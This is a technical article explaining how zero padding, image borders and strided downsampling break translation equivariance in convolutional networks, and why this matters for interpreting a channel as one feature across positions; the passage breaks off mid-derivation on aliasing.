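# Broken translation equivariance in convolutional networks and the identity of a channel's feature across positions

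## Why one channel is taken to be one feature at every position

A convolutional neural network, a type of neural network used mostly for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input. This gives it a symmetry called translation equivariance, which means that when the image shifts, the network's activations shift by a corresponding amount and otherwise stay the same. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, rely on this symmetry whenever they call a unit a "curve detector" without saying where in the image it detects curves.

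Real networks are only partly translation equivariant. Most pad the image border with artificial values, and most discard positions between layers. Either practice can make the same weights produce different outputs for the same pattern at different positions. Whether a channel still counts as one feature detector then depends on what "the same feature" means.

### From a filter to a feature map

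A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter or kernel, across an image. At each stop it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. Take a 3 × 3 filter whose three rows each read −1, 0, 1, and a grey image seven pixels wide in which every row reads 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, so that the left is dark and the right is bright. Over the three leftmost columns the sum is 0. One step to the right the filter covers columns of 0, 0 and 1, each of its rows contributes 1, and the sum is 3. Carrying on to the right-hand side gives

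$$0,\; 3,\; 3,\; 0,\; 0.$$

The filter gives a large value where dark turns to bright and zero where the brightness is uniform, so people would call it an edge detector.

The grid of outputs for one image is a feature map, and each position in it is a cell. A layer usually has many filters, each with its own feature map. A channel is one filter together with its outputs at all positions. A colour image already has three channels of its own (red, green and blue), and a filter sums over all the channels of its input as well as over its window. In full, the activation of channel $o$ at cell $(i,j)$ is

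$$H_{o,i,j} = \sigma\Big(u_o + \sum_{c}\sum_{a,b} K_{o,c,a,b}\, X_{c,\,i+a,\,j+b}\Big),$$

where $X$ is the input, $c$ runs over its channels, $a$ and $b$ run over the filter's window, $K$ holds the weights, $u_o$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as "replace negative numbers by zero". On the right-hand side the position $(i,j)$ appears only in $X$. Neither the weights nor the bias depend on it, and that is all that "weight sharing" means.

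Sharing weights across positions greatly reduces the number of parameters. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, starts from a layer that connects every pixel of a 1000 × 1000 image to every cell of an equally large output, which takes $10^{12}$ weights. Using the same weights at every position cuts this to about four million, and restricting each output cell to a small window of the image leaves a few dozen or a few hundred. A layer of 3 × 3 filters that turns a colour image into 64 feature maps has 1,792 parameters, whatever the size of the image.

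The receptive field of a cell is the region of the input image that can affect the cell's value. In the first layer of the example, it is 3 × 3 pixels. If the second layer also has 3 × 3 filters, each of its cells depends on a 3 × 3 block of first-layer cells, which together cover 5 × 5 pixels. The receptive field grows with depth in this way, and in a deep layer it may be as large as the image.

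In the example, the output is narrower than the input because the filter has to fit inside the image. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains that if nothing is added around the image, the output width is the number of steps the filter can take plus one for its starting position. Here the filter can take four steps, so the output is five cells wide. Padding is a margin of extra values, usually zeros, that lets the filter sit over the edge and keeps the map from shrinking. Stride is the number of cells the filter moves at each step. Course notes from the University of Central Florida give the output width as $(W - F + 2P)/S + 1$ cells, where $W$ is the input width, $F$ the filter width, $P$ the padding on each side and $S$ the stride. One ring of zeros would bring the example's output back to seven cells, and a stride of 2 without padding would reduce it to three.

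The third choice is pooling, which replaces each small window of a feature map with its maximum or average, typically with a stride of 2. Global average pooling replaces each whole feature map with the mean of its cells, leaving one number per channel. Many image classifiers do this just before computing class scores.

### Equivariance and invariance

Let $T$ be the operation that shifts an image by some number of pixels. A function $f$ is equivariant to the shift if

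$$f(Tx) = T'f(x),$$

where $T'$ is the corresponding shift of the output. The two shifts can differ in size: if the output has half the resolution of the input, moving the image by two pixels should move the feature map by one cell. A function is invariant if $f(Tx) = f(x)$. Bulusu, Favoni and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks*, treat invariance as the special case in which $T'$ does nothing.

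Moving the edge in the example one pixel to the right turns each image row into 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The filter now gives 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, which is the old output moved one cell to the right. The general proof for an unpadded convolution with stride 1 takes one line. Write $v = (v_1, v_2)$ for the shift and leave out the sum over channels:

$$[f(T_vX)]_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a,b} K_{a,b}\, X_{i-v_1+a,\; j-v_2+b} = [f(X)]_{i-v_1,\; j-v_2} = [T_v f(X)]_{i,j}.$$

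The middle step works because $K$ and $u$ are the same at $(i,j)$ and at $(i-v_1, j-v_2)$. The argument still holds when the same nonlinear function is applied to every cell. A stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant, since each layer passes the shift on to the next.

Conversely, an equivariant linear layer must share its weights. If the input is an image with a single bright pixel, the output shows the weights attached to that pixel. When the pixel moves, an equivariant layer must produce the same output in a new place, so the weights at both positions must match. Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, accordingly defines convolutional networks as the networks that are translation equivariant. This definition describes an ideal. The textbook proof assumes an infinite grid, so that no shift can push anything over an edge, and *Dive into Deep Learning* adds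 that on finite images the property holds only away from the borders. The proof also covers only shifts by whole pixels. An object that moves half a pixel in front of a camera produces a different set of pixel values, and the proof does not constrain how the filter responds to them.

For interpretability, a pattern that appears in two places matters more than a shift of the entire image. Weiler points out that when local patterns move independently of one another, like a figure in front of a still background, the responses of a network with small filters still move with them. This is because each activation in an unpadded, stride-1 network depends only on the pixels in the cell's receptive field, through a fixed function that is the same for every cell of a channel. Two cells in the same channel whose receptive fields contain identical pixels must therefore have identical activations, whatever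 the rest of the image contains.

If the feature map only shifts when the object moves, its mean and maximum are invariant to translation. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan, 2020) presents the standard argument that taking a global average or global maximum after a convolution removes the object's absolute location, and then challenges it.

### The inference from shared weights to a shared feature

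Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, give about the clearest statement of what interpretability researchers take from all this. Their article belongs to the Circuits thread, a series that tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Comparing their position with that of neuroscientists, they count translation equivariance among their biggest and least discussed advantages. A convolutional network has "one neuron for each feature instead of tens of thousands of translated copies", and they call this a key ingredient in making a systematic understanding of InceptionV1 plausible at all. (Their "neuron" here is a channel.)

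Because all positions share a channel's weights, the channel is taken to detect the same thing everywhere. On that assumption, a researcher may pool its activations from all positions and treat them as samples of one variable.

The third step is routine practice. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an earlier article on the same network, describes vision networks as running "the same feature detectors at every position in the image". *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) maps the patterns that InceptionV1 represents. It takes the activations at one random position from each of a million images and arranges them by similarity, with no record of where in its image each came from. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components, on shuffled activations from ten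 positions per image. Net2Vec, a method reviewed in Schwalbe's *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), applies a single linear test for a concept at every position in a layer.

People who rely on the inference know that it has exceptions. Olah and colleagues say that convolutional networks are equivariant "ignoring pooling, striding, etc", and InceptionV1 uses both pooling and striding. Activation Atlas avoids the edges of the image when sampling, and a footnote gives boundary effects as the reason. The caveat and the precaution are sensible, but they don't establish how large the exceptions are or how far from the edge one has to stay.

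The Circuits article also treats rotation and translation differently. InceptionV1 contains families of channels that look like rotated copies of one another, and the article recommends testing them by taking images that make one channel fire, rotating the images, and checking that the other channels fire as expected. It warns that one member of a family may be wired slightly differently, so treating the family as equivariant could leave gaps in the understanding. For translation, the article relies on the architecture instead. That would be fair if the architecture guaranteed the result, but with padding and stride in the network, it guarantees only the first step of the argument.

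Even when equivariance is perfect, pooling activations across positions can mix different distributions, because a channel applies the same function everywhere but image content varies with position. Photographs usually have sky at the top, for example, so a perfectly equivariant sky detector will have a higher average activation in the upper rows. A difference in average activation between two positions therefore doesn't prove that equivariance is broken. Showing that requires comparing the channel's responses to the same pattern at both positions.

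### Three senses of "same feature"

The phrase "the same feature at every position" can mean the same weights, the same response, or the same role. Interpretability claims often require the same response or role, but the architecture provides only the same weights.

A convolutional layer applies the *same weights* at every position by construction, because it has one filter per channel. Padding and stride don't change that. Locally connected layers also use small windows, but they learn a separate filter for each position.

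*Same response* means that a pattern produces the same activation wherever it appears. This requires every layer up to the one under study to be equivariant, because a channel in layer ten, for example, depends on the nine layers below it. Padding can break equivariance by putting values that were never in the image into some receptive fields. Stride can also break it because, as Bulusu and colleagues show, a layer with stride $s$ is in general equivariant only to shifts by multiples of $s$. Pooling has the same limitation, which comes from its stride rather than from taking the average or maximum.

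*Same role* means that an identical activation has an identical effect on later layers. It is a claim about what comes after the channel, so even perfect equivariance up to that point cannot secure it. Suppose a network flattens its last feature maps $h$ into one long list and feeds the list to a fully connected layer. The score for class $k$ is then

$$y_k = \sum_{c,i,j} W_{k,c,i,j}\, h_{c,i,j},$$

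and every cell has a weight of its own. An active wheel detector in the lower left could raise the score for "car" while the same activation in the upper right lowers it. With global average pooling over $N$ cells, followed by a linear layer, the score is

$$y_k = \sum_c V_{k,c}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} h_{c,i,j},$$

and every cell of channel $c$ counts for exactly $V_{k,c}/N$.

In an exercise in Dive into Deep Learning, an image contains one digit in one of the nine squares of a 3 × 3 grid, and the network has to name the square. If the grid wraps around at the edges, a network that averages equivariant feature maps over all positions cannot name the square, because moving the digit leaves every average unchanged. A network with the same feature maps can name it if the final layer has separate weights for each position, so the same channel responses can play different roles in the two networks.

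AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, keeps only the first sense intact. Its first convolution has a stride of 4, three pooling layers have a stride of 2, and it flattens its last feature maps before the fully connected layers. To test the effect of such choices, Bulusu and colleagues compared three kinds of network on problems from lattice physics: one with stride 1 throughout and global pooling, one with larger strides and global pooling, and one with larger strides and flattening. All three had convolutional layers and therefore shared weights. In most tasks, the best networks of the first kind, which is fully equivariant, performed and generalised significantly better than the rest. The setting favoured these networks more than photographs would, because the quantities to predict had the same translation symmetry and the grid wrapped around, leaving no border.

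Differences in role are harder to identify than differences in response, because the effect of an activation also depends on its neighbours. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* estimates how much each activation contributes to each class and notes that these contributions generally depend on the surrounding context. A floppy-ear activation beside a snout may contribute more to "Labrador" than one beside a sofa, and the difference need not be due to position. A fair comparison of roles across positions therefore requires moving the surroundings along with the activation.

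Global average pooling gives every cell equal weight, but only in the map it averages. Cells in earlier layers affect the average through other filters, which don't treat all cells alike. In an unpadded layer of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1, an interior cell falls inside nine windows and a corner cell inside one. A ring of padding raises the corner cell's count to four. So a network without padding can give the same response to a pattern at every position and still have fewer routes from the corner cells to the output.

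## How image borders make a channel respond differently by position

Padding puts values that aren't from the image into the convolution windows along the image's border. A row of five pixels is enough to show the effects.

### A mark on a blank image

Take a blank row, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, with one padded zero at each end, and the filter (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts a cell's left neighbour from its right neighbour. In the three middle cells the result is 1 − 1 = 0. The first cell has a padded zero on its left, so its result is 1 − 0 = 1. The last cell has one on its right, which makes its result 0 − 1 = −1. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, turns this into

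$$1,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0.$$

The channel now responds where the image begins, even though the image contains no edge. This can't happen without padding, because all windows on a blank image are then identical, and so are all cells of the resulting map. Any variation in a map computed from a blank image is therefore a border effect.

Later layers can move the mark. The filter (1, 0, 0) copies each cell's left neighbour, so one more layer gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and another gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A further channel can then combine the mark with the content of the image. Suppose $p_i$ is 1 in cells where an earlier channel has detected a wheel and 0 elsewhere, and $m_i$ is the mark. The channel

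$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p_i + m_i - 1)$$

is 1 only where a wheel and the mark coincide, so it detects wheels only near the left border. The channel $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_i - m_i)$ does the reverse and detects wheels everywhere except at the mark. Each of these channels has the same weights in all its cells, and each gives a different response to the same wheel in different places.

On a photograph, unlike a blank image, the first filter would also respond to ordinary edges, and its response at the border would vary with the brightness there. A bias can provide a signal that doesn't depend on the image. A first-layer channel with all its weights at zero and a bias of 1 outputs 1 in every cell for every image. The second layer pads that map with zeros, so the worked example applies there whatever the image shows. A trained network doesn't need a perfectly constant channel. ReLU outputs are never negative,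 so zero is their minimum, and padding any usually positive channel with zeros creates a step at the border.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, observed this border effect in a trained traffic-light detector. They fed it an all-zero image and averaged each layer's feature maps. The first layer's average map was constant because the padded zeros matched the image. The second layer's was constant except for a frame one cell wide, because the first layer's biases had shifted its output away from zero while the padding was still zero. The frame grew thicker in later layers, and from about the eighth layer its lines began to spread inwards.

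The size of the step is easy to calculate. If a map has the constant value $c$, then before the ReLU the response at the left border (away from the corners) differs from the interior response by

$$-c \times (\text{sum of the weights in the filter's left column}).$$

On a map that is 1 everywhere, with one pixel of zero padding, the filter (−1, 0, 1) outputs 0 in the interior and +1 at the left border, where its left weight falls on the padding. With a single input channel, a filter's output on a constant nonzero map changes at the left border unless the filter's left column sums to zero. With several input channels, each adds its own change. The changes at the other three borders depend on the sums of the filter's right column, top row and bottom row, so one channel can be too high along one side of the image and too low along another.

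### What other kinds of padding do

Padding can also use values other than zero. Circular padding takes the missing value from the opposite end of the row. Symmetric padding mirrors the row and repeats the border cell, so the first cell's left neighbour is a copy of that cell. Reflect padding mirrors the row without repeating the border cell, so the left neighbour is a copy of the second cell. The table shows the result of applying the filter (−1, 0, 1) and then a ReLU to the blank row and to a ramp, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, such as a patch of sky that brightens from left to right. The last column shows how often each of the five pixels enters a window.

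| Padding | Value left of the first cell | Output, blank row | Output, ramp | Uses of each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Circular | fifth pixel | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Reflect | second pixel | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2, 4, 3, 4, 2 |
| Symmetric | first pixel | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

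Only zero padding changes the response near the border of a blank image, but every kind of padding changes it somewhere on the ramp. Replacing the zeros with more natural values therefore removes the border effect that appears on every image and leaves those that depend on the image's content.

Circular padding makes a layer exactly equivariant to shifts that wrap the image around, but real shifts don't wrap. The left and right sides of a photograph seldom match, so the wrapped image has a seam, always at the border. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, offer this as a conjecture to explain one of their results. They trained a five-layer network with each kind of padding, froze it, and then trained a small read-out to predict how far to the right each cell lay. Predicted and true positions had a rank correlation of 0.41 with zero padding and 0.30 with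 circular padding. Reflecting or repeating the border values gave about 0.21, hardly more than the 0.20 of a network without padding. Partial convolution, which pads with zeros and then scales the result up to compensate, scored 0.42, so it hid position no better than plain zero padding.

With symmetric padding, the convolution uses every pixel equally often, but not with the same weights. In the example, it multiplies the first pixel by −1 twice and by 0 once, but never by +1, because the weight +1 applies to a cell's right-hand neighbour and no cell lies to the left of the first pixel.

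Zero padding probably remains the default because it is convenient. According to Alsallakh and colleagues, it is up to 50% faster than other padding methods in training and inference.

### How many weights reach each pixel

Kayhan approaches the border from the other direction and asks how many of a filter's weights are ever applied to a given pixel. Take a row of $n$ pixels and a filter of width $2k+1$. Pixel $a$ lies in the windows centred on $a-k$ up to $a+k$, which makes $2k+1$ windows if all of them exist. Valid convolution is convolution without padding, and it allows only the centres from $k+1$ to $n-k$. Same convolution pads by $k$ cells on each side, so that the output is as long as the input, and it allows the centres from 1 to $n$. Full convolution pads by $2k$ cells on each side and allows every window that touches the image. For a row of at least $4k+1$ pixels the counts are

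$$C_{\text{valid}}(a) = \min(a,\; n-a+1,\; 2k+1),$$
$$C_{\text{same}}(a) = \min(a+k,\; n-a+k+1,\; 2k+1),$$
$$C_{\text{full}}(a) = 2k+1.$$

In a row of seven pixels with a filter of width 3, the number of outputs each pixel contributes to is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 under valid convolution and 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 under same convolution. Under full convolution, it is 3 for every pixel. In two dimensions the row and column counts multiply, so with a 3×3 filter and full convolution, a corner pixel contributes to nine outputs, the same as an interior pixel.

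The inequality grows with depth. After two layers with valid padding, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the output, and after two layers with same padding they have 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8 and 5. Alsallakh and colleagues call this unevenness "foveation", after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. They map it by setting every weight in a network to 1 and counting the paths from each pixel to the output.

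A filter weight that is never applied to a border pixel can reveal position, even if no padded value affects the result. The filter (1, 0, 0) copies each cell's left neighbour. If its input is a black row with one bright pixel in the last cell, the copy belongs in the next cell to the right, which doesn't exist, so the whole output is zero. The global maximum of the output is therefore 0 when the bright pixel is in the last cell and 1 when it is anywhere else. Kayhan has this mechanism in mind, in which a filter can place its output outside the map for some positions and inside it for others.

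### Whether removing the padding removes the position

Kayhan concludes from these counts that valid convolution is the most able to exploit absolute location, that zero-padded same convolution can also exploit it, and that circular and full convolution cannot. Islam and colleagues write that "a lack of padding precludes position encoding". The two papers seem to disagree about whether padding causes a network to encode position or helps prevent it.

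They describe different quantities. Without padding, a cell's activation depends only on the pixels in its receptive field, so someone examining the activations in one small neighbourhood can only guess its position from the content. Islam and colleagues examine activations this way, using a single 3 × 3 filter as the read-out. "Precludes" is a strong word for a measured correlation of 0.20, but some of that correlation may come from the content of photographs, which varies with position, and the claim is strictly true for a blank image.

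Kayhan examines how the output after global pooling depends on which windows exist. With stride 1, a receptive field of width $R$ fits into an image of width $n$ in only $n-R+1$ places, so each spot within the receptive field passes over only $n-R+1$ pixels. If the receptive field is as wide as the image, the map has a single cell and each spot corresponds to one fixed pixel. The channel still responds the same way at every cell, but only because there is one cell, so moving an object across the image could change the channel's activation in any way.

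Kayhan tested the prediction by training networks to determine whether a red or a green block was on the left in small images with a black background. In training, the blocks were near the top in all examples of one class and near the bottom in all examples of the other, so height predicted the class even though it was irrelevant to the task. An unpadded four-layer network scored 100.0% on new images with the same arrangement and 0.2% when the heights were swapped, so it had learned only height. With zero-padded same convolution, the scores were 99.8% and 8.4%. Circular padding scored 73.7% on both sets, and full convolution scored 89.7% on both. The unpadded result is less surprising because the network may have had few windows to pool over. With a stride of 2 in three of the four layers, and assuming filters of width 3, a 32 × 32 image shrinks to a final map of 2 × 2 cells.

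Removing the padding lets a channel respond to the same pattern in the same way in every cell, but the pooled total then varies more with the pattern's position. This helps a researcher who reads individual cells, but it may hurt a classifier that averages the map or takes its maximum.

The evidence about full convolution conflicts in a similar way. Full convolution treats all pixels alike by both the count and the red-and-green test, but Islam and colleagues found that position was easier to read out with more padding. When they applied their read-out directly to photographs, the correlation rose from 0.01 with no padding to 0.27 with one ring of zeros and 0.40 with two. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero-Padding* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain the difference. It proves that a stack of full, zero-padded convolutions is exactly translation equivariant, while an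 unpadded convolution can fail when the pattern lies at the edge, because it cuts off part of the pattern's response. The theorem assumes linear layers without biases and a pattern surrounded by zeros.

Under those conditions, padded zeros are the same as the background. The images of red and green blocks on black nearly meet them. A photograph does not, because it fills the frame and the zeros around it form a visible edge. Even on a black image, a positive bias would make the background positive after the first layer, so the next layer's zero padding would differ from it. Full convolution makes each pixel count equally often, but it doesn't remove the edge that padding creates.

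### How far the border reaches

The zone that padding can affect grows with every padded layer. Suppose padding can affect $b$ cells on the left of a layer's input, and the layer has padding $p$ and stride $s$. A cell of the output belongs to the zone if its window includes a padded value or an affected cell, so the new zone is

$$b' = \left\lceil \frac{b+p}{s} \right\rceil$$

cells wide, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 3 × 3 filters, one ring of padding and stride 1, the zone grows by one cell per layer. A stride of 2 roughly halves the number of affected cells, but each cell then stands for twice as many pixels, and every later layer extends the zone by a full cell of the coarser grid. At a total stride of 32, one more 3 × 3 layer moves the limit inwards by 32 pixels.

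ResNet-18 is a widely used image classifier with 18 layers and skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. For a 224-pixel image, its last stage turns 14 × 14 maps into 7 × 7 maps using four 3 × 3 convolutions, the first with stride 2. Suppose the earlier layers had no border effects. The last stage's own padding can then affect the following columns:

| After convolution | From the left | From the right |
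|---|---|---|
| 1 (stride 2) | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1–2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 6–7 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 5–7 |

After the third convolution, padding has reached every cell except a 2 × 2 block in the middle. After the fourth, it has reached those too, so the last stage's padding is enough by itself to reach every cell of the final map. The first row of the table is asymmetric because the strided layer never uses the padding on its right.

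Padding can fall within a cell's receptive field and still have little effect on the cell. A cell in the fourth column connects to the last stage's input by 81 horizontal paths, three choices at each of four layers, and only one of them starts in the padding. With arbitrary weights, the padding's influence would usually be slight. But training can strengthen it, and Kayhan found that a ResNet-18 trained to tell two locations apart could do so with objects 128 pixels from the nearest edge.

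Alsallakh and colleagues compared path counts in two larger networks of the same family, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, on 225-pixel images. ResNet-101 has twice as many layers with wide filters, and the strip of under-used pixels around the image border was twice as wide. In a larger image, the strip stays the same width and the uniform centre grows. A recommended distance from the edge, in pixels, would therefore have to depend on the architecture and the layer.

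### Why 224 pixels is an awkward size

The missing padding on the right of the strided layer comes from the arithmetic of the image size. By the earlier formula, a layer with input width $w_{\text{in}}$, filter width $f$, stride $s$ and padding $p$ on each side has an output width $w_{\text{out}}$ of $(w_{\text{in}} - f + 2p)/s + 1$, rounded down. If the division leaves a remainder, the filter stops short of the right-hand end and never uses the last columns there. Both sides contribute their padding equally only if nothing remains:

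$$w_{\text{in}} = s\,(w_{\text{out}}-1) + f - 2p.$$

Alsallakh and colleagues derive this condition and apply it to ResNet-18, which halves its maps five times. The first of the five layers has filters of width 7 with padding 3, and the others have a width of 3 with padding 1. In both cases $f - 2p = 1$, and the condition becomes $w_{\text{in}} = 2w_{\text{out}} - 1$, or equivalently

$$w_{\text{in}} - 1 = 2\,(w_{\text{out}} - 1).$$

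The image width minus one must therefore be divisible by 32, so the width has to be $32a + 1$ for some whole number $a$. A width of 225 works, since $225 = 32 \times 7 + 1$, and the maps shrink from 225 to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8 cells. The usual width of 224 gives 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. The input width is then even at all five downsampling layers, so the condition fails at each one. In the first of these layers, the windows use three columns of padding on the left and two on the right. In the other four, they use one on the left and none on the right. The top and bottom differ in the same way.

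During training, padding zeros therefore fall on the top and left sides of these layers' filters more often than on the other two sides. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the filters of each layer in several trained ResNets and found strong asymmetries close to the downsampling layers. Training with 225-pixel images greatly reduced the asymmetries and slightly raised accuracy. Circular padding and partial convolution also gave nearly symmetric average filters at 224 pixels, so the zeros and their uneven use at that image size appear to cause the asymmetry together.

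No single image size suits every network. VGG-16, an older classifier, shrinks its feature maps using 2 × 2 pooling windows with a stride of 2 and no padding, so $f - 2p = 2$ and the image width must be a multiple of 32. A 224 × 224 image works, but with a 225 × 225 image the first pooling layer discards the last row and column.

Padding the sides evenly makes the border effect symmetric but doesn't remove it. With a 225-pixel input, ResNet-18's last stage still pads all four sides of its maps, and by the same count as before, the padding reaches all 64 cells of the final 8 × 8 map.

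### Zero padding as partial knowledge of location

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, fit the border into an exact theory of what a convolutional network computes. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. At each step a network estimates how every pixel should change. Kamb and Ganguli ask what the best possible estimate would be if the change at pixel $x$ could depend only on a patch around $x$, and only through a function that is the same for all pixels. The answer is

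$$M_t[\phi](x) = \sum_{\varphi \in P^x} \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\varphi(0) - \phi(x)}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; W(\varphi \mid \phi, x).$$

Here $\phi$ is the current noisy image, $\varphi$ runs over a collection $P^x$ of patches from the training images, and $\varphi(0)$ is the central pixel of such a patch. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases, and the weight $W$ is larger when $\varphi$ is more similar to the patch around $x$. Each pixel thus moves towards the central pixels of the training patches that resemble its surroundings.

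The border affects the result only through the pixel's patch collection $P^x$. With circular padding, every pixel has the same collection, which contains patches from all positions in all training images. With zero padding, a patch near the border contains exact zeros. Noise has zero probability of producing exact zeros, so they identify how the patch overlaps the border. The collection for an interior pixel therefore contains interior patches, the collection for a pixel near an edge contains patches from the same distance along the same edge, and the collection for a pixel near a corner contains only patches from that exact position. The same function is applied to the patch at every position. Kamb and Ganguli describe the effect as restoring to each pixel "some knowledge of its location".

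To test the formula, they generated images from the same starting noise with the formula and with trained networks, then compared the results pixel by pixel. For zero-padded ResNets on four sets of small images, the median $r^2$ (squared correlation) was between 0.94 and 0.96. These ResNets had a receptive field of at most 17 × 17 pixels in 32 × 32 images, so the padding could not affect the central 16 × 16 pixels.

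Kamb and Ganguli also trained UNets, which shrink an image and enlarge it again. A UNet's receptive field covers the whole image, so padding could affect every pixel. Yet on three of the four image sets, a formula that restricts each pixel to training patches from exactly its own location predicted the UNets' outputs no better than the formula with partial information about location. The exception was CelebA, a collection of aligned photographs of faces, where the median $r^2$ was 0.90 with exact location and 0.85 with partial information. They suggest that the UNet used the border to determine exact positions in this case because eyes, noses and mouths appear in nearly the same places in every picture.

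## How downsampling makes a channel respond differently to small shifts

Downsampling would break translation equivariance even in an infinite image, where padding would have no effect because there are no borders. ResNet-18 reduces a row of 224 pixels to seven cells in its last feature map, so neighboring cells are 32 pixels apart. When an object moves by one pixel, its activations would have to move by 1/32 of a cell to preserve equivariance, but the map has no positions between cells.

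### Which shifts a stride allows

In one dimension, and leaving out the bias, a convolution of stride $s$ computes

$$h_i = \sum_a K_a X_{si+a}.$$

Now move the image $t$ pixels to the right, so that $X_{j-t}$ takes the place of $X_j$. The new map is

$$h'_i = \sum_a K_a X_{si-t+a} = \sum_a K_a X_{s(i-t/s)+a}.$$

If $t$ is a multiple of $s$, the right-hand side equals $h_{i-t/s}$, which is the old map moved by $t/s$ cells. For any other $t$, $i-t/s$ isn't a whole number, so the old map has no cell at that index. This derivation follows Bulusu and colleagues.

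The strides of successive layers multiply. If two layers each have a stride of 2, the second layer's map follows a shift exactly only when the first layer's map moves by an even number of cells, so the image must move by a multiple of four pixels. Five such layers, as in ResNet-18, give a total stride of 32. One in 32 horizontal shifts and one in 32 vertical shifts meet the condition, so the architecture guarantees equivariance for 1 in 1,024 two-dimensional shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, put the total stride of another classifier, InceptionResNetV2, at 60, which reduces the guarantee to 1 in 3,600 shifts. They also quote a 1992 paper by Simoncelli and colleagues that had already stated the limitation for any system built from convolution and subsampling.

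These fractions count only the shifts covered by the guarantee. Other shifts might change a feature map a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the discarded cells contained.

### The cells that pooling discards

A strided layer is equivalent to applying the filter or pooling window at every position, then keeping every $s$-th result. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) splits both strided convolution and max pooling this way. The first step is equivariant, so only the second breaks equivariance.

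Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max pooling. Take the signal

$$0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1$$

and replace each pair of values with its maximum. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves one place to the left and wraps around, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The pattern of alternating values has disappeared, and the average has doubled from 0.5 to 1. Global average pooling would pass that change on to the classifier.

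Taking the maximum of every neighbouring pair, without skipping any, gives the dense signal

$$0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1.$$

Counting from zero, its even cells hold 0, 1, 0, 1, which is the output before the shift, and its odd cells hold 1, 1, 1, 1, which is the output after it. The pooling layer always keeps the even cells, and the shift moves the contents of the odd cells into them.

Signal-processing engineers call these interleaved subsets polyphase components. A stride of $s$ has $s$ of them in one dimension and $s^2$ in an image. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, describe the failure in these terms: a shift only reorders the components (and may move their contents along), but a conventional layer always picks the one in the same place. For a stride of 2, let $A$ be the sum of all the dense values and $B$ the sum with alternating signs, so that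 even cells count positively and odd cells negatively. Then

$$\text{sum of even cells} = \frac{A+B}{2}, \qquad \text{sum of odd cells} = \frac{A-B}{2}.$$

In the example, $A = 6$ and $B = -2$, which gives sums of 2 and 4. The pooled total is independent of the shift only if $B$ is zero.

Xu and colleagues show that the information a fixed grid loses is the sampling phase, the position of the content relative to the grid. They choose which component to keep based on the feature map's content, for instance the one that contains the largest activation, and record the choice as a number between 0 and $s-1$. The kept values and this number together form an exactly equivariant output. In a network that halves the resolution five times, the record is five binary digits, which combine into a number from 0 to 31 that gives the phase. An ordinary network neither adjusts its grid to the phase nor records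 it, so the phase shows up as changes in the activations.

### Aliasing, and what blurring repairs

Subsampling preserves some signals better than others. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same max pooling to a ramp (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) and gets 1, 3, 5 before a one-step shift and 2, 4, 6 after it. This also breaks strict equivariance, because the old output contains no 2. Interpolation could still recover the new output from the old one, since 2 lies halfway between 1 and 3, but it couldn't produce 1, 1, 1, 1 from 0, 1, 0, 1.

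The sampling theorem explains the difference. A signal is a sum of waves of different lengths, and samples taken every $s$ cells can represent only waves longer than $2s$ cells. The frequency of a wave $2s$ cells long is called the Nyquist limit. Shorter waves still affect the samples, but they are aliased, meaning that each has the same values at the sampled cells as some longer wave. Zhang gives the example of a film in which a wheel seems to turn backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second.

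The dense max-pooled signal is simple enough to write out as waves:

$$x_n = 0.75 \;-\; 0.5\cos\frac{\pi n}{2} \;-\; 0.25\cos \pi n.$$

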